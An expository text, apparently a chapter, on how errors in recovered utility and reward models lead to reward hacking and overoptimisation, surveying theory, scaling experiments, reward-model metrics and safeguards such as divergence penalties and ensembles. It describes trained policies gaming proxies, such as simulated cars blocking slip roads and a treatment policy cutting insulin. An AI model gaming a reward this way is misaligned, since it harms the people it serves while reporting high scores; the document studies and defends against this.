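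Even when the true reward is reliable, the bounds describe the worst case. Soundness guarantees that some constant U exists, but U can be large, and the proof includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. A trained policy may lose far less than the bound allows, as in Ana's park. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the results of training a policy, which measures the loss directly in at least one environment.

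## What a recovered utility must satisfy to be useful

A single error in a recovered utility function can cause the worst possible decision. Suppose 1,000 options have true utilities of 1 to 1,000, and a fitting procedure recovers them all correctly except that it gives the worst option a utility of 1,001. A machine that picks the option with the highest recovered utility will then pick the worst one, even though the recovered utilities have a Spearman correlation of 0.994 with the true ones. Pairwise accuracy is also high, at 99.8%, because only the 999 pairs that include the worst option are in the wrong order, out of 499,500.

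### What each use requires

Prediction is the least demanding use. When we forecast which of two random options a person will pick, this function gets the order wrong in one pair out of 500, and the size of its one error hardly matters. The test pairs only need to resemble the pairs we want to forecast and, if the forecast is a probability, the utility gaps also need to be about right.

A utility function used to choose from a short list must rank the best option first on the lists that actually come up. If it does, the order of the other options doesn't matter. If we draw five of the 1,000 options at random, the worst one is among them once in 200 draws. The machine then loses 800 units on average, so average regret over all draws is 4.

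Choosing among gambles also requires the right gaps between utilities, as Ana's raffle showed. An error in an outcome's utility counts in proportion to the outcome's probability, so a gamble with a 1% chance of the worst option looks 10 units better than it is. If no outcome's recovered utility is off by more than ε once we match the zero and unit of the two functions, the regret is at most 2ε. This is because the true value of the gamble the machine picks is at least its recovered value minus ε. That recovered value is at least as high as the best gamble's recovered value, and the best gamble's recovered value is at least its true value minus ε.

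This guarantee holds for any number of options, so it would also protect us from an AI system that searches very hard for a high score. But it is difficult to check, because tests on a sample of options estimate the average error, which is 1 in this example, and not the largest error, which is 1,000. A language model's options are all the texts it could write, and nobody can check the largest error among those.

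The table shows how the average true utility of the machine's choice changes as the search gets stronger. The machine draws n of the 1,000 options at random and takes the one with the highest recovered utility. With probability n/1,000 the draw includes the worst option, which the machine then takes. Otherwise it takes the best option in the draw. The average true utility is therefore 1 + n(1,000 − n)/(n + 1).

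| Options drawn | Average recovered utility of the choice | Average true utility of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 501.5 | 500.5 |
| 5 | 835.2 | 830.2 |
| 31 | 970.7 | 939.7 |
| 100 | 992.1 | 892.1 |
| 500 | 1,000.0 | 500.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,001.0 | 1.0 |

Searching harder increases the true utility up to about 31 draws, after which the true utility falls while the recovered utility keeps rising. The function is the same in every row, so we can't determine whether it is safe to use by testing it alone, without also knowing how hard the machine will search.

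### Goodhart's law and the tails of the error

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. We can write a recovered utility U as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. Selecting for high U selects for high V, but also for high X.

In the mildest case, V and X are independent and both follow Gaussian distributions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the average true utility of an option whose recovered utility is x:

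E[V] + (x − E[V] − E[X]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If the true utility and the error both average 0, and the true utility has three times the variance of the error, options that score 8 have an average true utility of 6. The score is too high, but options with higher scores are still better on average, so searching harder for a high score does not make the expected result worse.

That can change if large errors are common enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the usual way of training language models, which rewards a high score and penalises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original one. The earlier formula for this divergence has one p · ln(p/q) term for each possible output, where p is the output's probability under the trained model and q is its probability under the original. Kwa et al. show that the result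 depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Suppose errors are heavy-tailed, with a probability of 1/x² of exceeding x. Outputs with errors above 1,000 make up a millionth of what the original model writes. A policy that raises their share to 1% adds at least 10 to the average score, with a divergence from the original of only 0.08. A policy that raises the share of outputs with errors above 100,000 to 0.01% also adds at least 10, with a divergence of 0.001. The penalty is very small for both policies, although neither needs to be any better for the user. If the probability of an error above x were e^(−x), both policies would have a divergence of about 10.

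Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can score arbitrarily high while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and having no higher true utility. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true utility, and the true utility is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true utility without limit. Selecting outputs that score above a very high threshold has similar results. When the error has a much heavier tail than the true utility, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error, so the selected outputs are on average no better than random ones.

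To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a language model were close to Gaussian. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results suggest light tails, but the evidence is indirect because it concerns the scores rather than the errors.

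The independence assumption is more doubtful, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice. It also fails in the example with 1,000 options, where the one large error belongs to the worst option. At worst, independent errors can make the result no better than a random choice, but errors that favour bad options can make it far worse than that.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

A proxy is a reward function that someone optimises in place of the true one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a very strict standard for proxies. It calls a proxy hackable if one policy can have higher expected proxy reward than another but lower expected true reward. If no two policies differ in this way, the proxy is unhackable, and increasing the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

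In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. Valuing the rooms equally when their true values differ can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the other two rooms above cleaning the kitchen.

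These cases are safe only if the robot always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose instead that it can choose at random whether to clean a room, and that the proxy ignores the kitchen. One policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 50% of the time. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, at 0.6 to 0.5, even though its true reward is 0.6 and the second policy's is 1.5.

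Skalse and colleagues prove that, if all random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions treats all policies as equal. This follows from the geometry behind STARC distances. Unless the two functions point in the same direction, some change in how often a policy takes each action raises one and lowers the other.

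Hardly any function fitted to human data will meet this standard. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are perhaps better seen as aids to training than as specifications to optimise. They acknowledge that the definition of hackability is conservative, because a single pair of policies can make a proxy hackable even if no training run would compare them.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition that ordinary proxies can meet. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reward training. A proxy is r-correlated if its Pearson correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of their simulations, the goal was for a few automated cars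 to reduce everyone's commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. Higher average speed and shorter commutes are correlated in normal traffic. When optimised for average speed, the cars blocked the slip roads so that motorway traffic flowed freely, while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely.

They also prove a lower bound on how much a policy improves on the base policy:

(true gain)/σ ≥ (1/r) · [(proxy gain)/σ′ − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

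Here σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy is from the base policy. To calculate it, we divide each action's frequency under the new policy by its frequency under the base policy, average this ratio over actions drawn from the new policy, and subtract 1.

We can apply the bound to the 1,000 options, with a random choice as the base policy. The Pearson correlation is also 0.994. A machine that picks at random among the 100 options with the highest recovered utility has χ² = 9, and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 357 units of true utility. The actual gain is 441. A machine that always picks the top option has χ² = 999, and the bound allows a loss of up to 501, which is close to the actual loss of 499.5.

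*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* notes that this definition is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. This definition can be too lenient. In the table of draws, the true utility starts to fall after about 31 draws but stays above that of a random choice until 499. By this definition, a machine that makes 400 draws isn't reward hacking, although it would do much better with fewer.

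### Overoptimisation in experiments

Gao and colleagues measured in 2022 how true reward changes as optimisation gets stronger. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the true utility. They used its scores to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. With d as the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model, the true score followed

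- d(α − βd) when the system wrote n answers and kept the one with the highest score (best-of-n)
- d(α − β · ln d) under reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that value. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Independent Gaussian errors can't fully explain the fall, because with those errors alone the true score would never decline.

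Larger reward models and more data raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did barely better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation than smaller ones and peaked at about the same divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, so skipping the explicit utility function doesn't avoid the problem.

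The 2022 study didn't find a clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. They assume that the true rewards of responses are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, no method can improve the average true reward by more than

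σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit on K arises because reaching better responses requires moving further from the original model. The limit on M arises because the comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and we know nothing about the rest. If p is 0.01, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3σ and a million allow 4.5σ, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by only 37%. The formula also suggests increasing K roughly in line with the logarithm of pM. If K is lower than this, some of the information in the comparisons goes unused, while raising it further mostly adds risk.

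To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true utility and trained smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, a constant plus a multiple of √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward over all values of n, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The data clearly support slow growth but hardly distinguish between the two logarithmic formulas, and ln M fitted this reward model slightly better when the labels were noisy. The experiments only selected or reweighted existing responses, so they don't show whether the rule holds when training changes the language model itself.

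Newer training methods show similar divergence. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) examines language models trained on scores from written checklists. In a medical task, the score on a separate test rose to 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the checklist score kept climbing to 72%. In a science task, the separate score fell by 22 percentage points from its peak within 600 steps. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a legal reasoning model whose true reward stayed near zero from the start while its proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7. That proxy was deliberately designed to reward surface features as a test, so the result doesn't show how often this happens with proxies that developers trust.

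Whether optimising a flawed proxy improves the true reward at first depends on which outputs the proxy misjudges. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies in a system with a handful of possible outputs and an initial true reward of 0.31. One proxy overrates bad outputs that are rare at first. As optimisation gets stronger, the true reward rises to about 0.67 and then drops to 0.40. The other proxy has its largest error on an output that is already common, and the true reward falls from the start.

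### Test scores and trained policies

Developers usually choose a reward model by its pairwise accuracy on a benchmark. This works if reward models with higher accuracy produce better language models, but they often don't.

One reason is that accuracy measures only order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, which is how much the scores vary across the answers that a particular language model tends to write. Training raises the probability of answers that score above the average. If all the likely answers have nearly the same score, there is almost nothing to raise. They prove that the time needed to improve the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

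(reward variance)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. Suppose a reward model scores gibberish at −1 and competent answers between 0.50 and 0.52, all in the right order. Its accuracy is perfect, but a language model that already writes competent answers will learn very slowly from it. A weaker model that writes gibberish half the time will learn much faster from the same scores. So no single reward model is best for all language models. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a proxy with higher variance could give better results than training on the true reward.

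*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines which scoring errors matter during training. A high score for a bad answer is harmful because training favors that answer. A middling score for a bad but common answer can also be harmful, because training may get stuck on it. But many errors are benign. If an answer's score is below the average for the language model's current answers, training usually makes that answer rarer, whatever its exact score. Errors on very improbable answers also have little effect over a limited amount of training, since training seldom encounters them. Similarly, the mistake about the worst of the 1,000 options was nearly harmless at five draws but disastrous at 1,000.

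Some errors in the proxy reward even speed up training. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy initially gives the mediocre answer much more often than the best one. If it is trained on the true reward, it first concentrates on the mediocre answer and then stalls, because a policy that nearly always gives the same answer changes very slowly. If the proxy gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy learns the best answer without stalling. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long.

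They turn this into a measure called harm-aware accuracy. It counts a comparison as correct whenever ordinary pairwise accuracy does, and also when the rejected answer scores below the average of the language model's own answers. For example, if the preferred answer scores 0.5, the rejected one scores 1 and the average is 2, the comparison is wrong under ordinary accuracy but correct under harm-aware accuracy.

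Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the true utility. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But its Spearman correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, so harm-aware accuracy is still not a reliable basis for choosing a reward model.

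*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a much stronger predictor of how well training works is whether the reward model's reasons are correct. It studies reward models that write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. Two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. On one of them, they scored 74.1% and 74.7%, but when they chose the right answer, Qwen3-14B's reasons were wrong 40% of the time and RRM-32B's 59%. A language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B received higher reward but got worse on tests of its abilities. For instance, when someone says their presentation went badly, a reward model may correctly prefer a sympathetic reply, but do so because the reply has bullet points. Training can then make the language model use more bullet points without making it more sympathetic.

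Their F-Score is the share of comparisons in which both the choice and the reasons are right. Another AI model judges the reasons. The table gives each measure's Pearson correlation with the average performance of the trained language models.

| Benchmark | Accuracy of the choice | F-Score |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.220 | 0.963 |

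The contrast depends heavily on one reward model, RRM-32B. Without it, the results that Lai and colleagues list for the other six give correlations on HelpSteer3 of about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the F-Score. The F-Score was still useful because it identified the one reward model that caused a collapse, which accuracy had missed. But seven reward models are too few to establish a correlation of 0.95, and two of them came from a training method designed to improve the reasons.

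Training a reward model only for accuracy can also make its reasons worse, which is another example of Goodhart's law, with benchmark accuracy as the target. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct choices with wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can identify which of two answers meets a particular user's criteria when both are of high general quality. The best reward model reached 75.9% accuracy in its strongest subject area. Ma and colleagues then ranked six reward models by this accuracy and by the quality of the answers they led to. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.26 for best-of-16 selection and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older personalised benchmarks.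 A random ordering of six models would give a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time, so this evidence is too weak to support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that developers can use the benchmark to select reward models with confidence.

A reward model also has to cope with inputs that differ slightly from the test. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward model suitable for a given disturbance, such as typing errors or a change of format, if its average confidence in the preferred answers falls by no more than a chosen margin. Suppose average confidence drops from 90% to 60% when prompts contain typing errors. Accuracy might not change, but further disturbance could easily reverse the ranking. This check can expose a fragile reward model before it is used for training, but it doesn't cover the unusual outputs that optimisation will find.

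### Safeguards and their costs

Since no test guarantees that a recovered utility function is safe to optimise, developers also limit how much they rely on it. The simplest safeguard is to search less hard, for example by picking at random among the 100 options with the highest recovered utility. This gives an average true utility of 941.5, even though the option with the lowest true utility is among them. If the recovered function were perfect, however, this rule would lose 49.5 units on average for no benefit.

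The usual penalty for divergence from the original model also has a drawback, because tighter limits rule out more good responses along with the bad ones. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, a divergence of at most 2 limits the gain to 2σ, and a divergence of at most 0.5 limits it to σ. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early. Stopping at the right moment requires a trusted measure of true reward, which in practice means collecting new human judgments during training.

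Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual penalty measures the wrong thing in tasks with many steps. It compares the actions two policies take in each situation, but small differences in action can add up to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step to save money led to dangerous glucose levels. They therefore penalise the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' distributions of situations and actions, as their bound suggests. For chatbots that give a single answer, this is the same as comparing the answers. The table shows the true reward with each kind of limit, where higher is better.

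| Task | Base policy | Proxy without a limit | Usual penalty | Chi-squared penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes treatment (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Without a limit, every policy ended up far worse than the base policy. The chi-squared penalty prevented this in all four tasks, and in diabetes treatment it achieved most of the possible improvement. In the pandemic task it achieved only about a ninth, because a good policy there has to behave very differently from the base policy. These results are somewhat optimistic because the table reports the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and someone who doesn't know the true reward can't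 choose the strength that way. Laidlaw and colleagues derive a recommended strength of σ′ · √(1 − r²), and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also starts from it. However, calculating it requires the correlation with the true reward.

Uncertainty estimates offer a more selective safeguard. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the ideal proxy scores each response by its expected true reward, given all the comparisons and the prior. Any policy based on those comparisons then has the same expected true reward as expected proxy reward, so optimising the proxy more strongly can't reduce true reward on average. For example, if an analyst believes there is a 1% chance that the option scored 1,001 is really worth 1, its corrected score is 991, and the machine will choose the option scored 1,000 instead.

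This protection is only as good as the prior and the choice model behind the estimates. Developers often train several reward models and lower an answer's score when the models disagree about it. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that such ensembles and other pessimistic corrections reduce overoptimisation, though the title of one paper they cite says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles also miss any mistake that all the models share. Even when the scores are right, pessimism can lead to a worse choice. If one answer is certainly worth 6 and another is worth 9 on average with a standard deviation of 4, subtracting one standard deviation lowers the second answer's score to 5. The first answer is then chosen, although it is worth 3 less on average.

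Developers can also collect more feedback where optimisation has exposed an error. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a proxy this way and proves, under its assumptions, that a policy optimised for the repaired proxy does at least as well as the base policy. In the example with 1,000 options, one comparison between the machine's choice and almost any other option would probably reveal the mistake. Optimising a language model can expose new errors after each repair, so people have to keep judging its outputs while optimisation continues.
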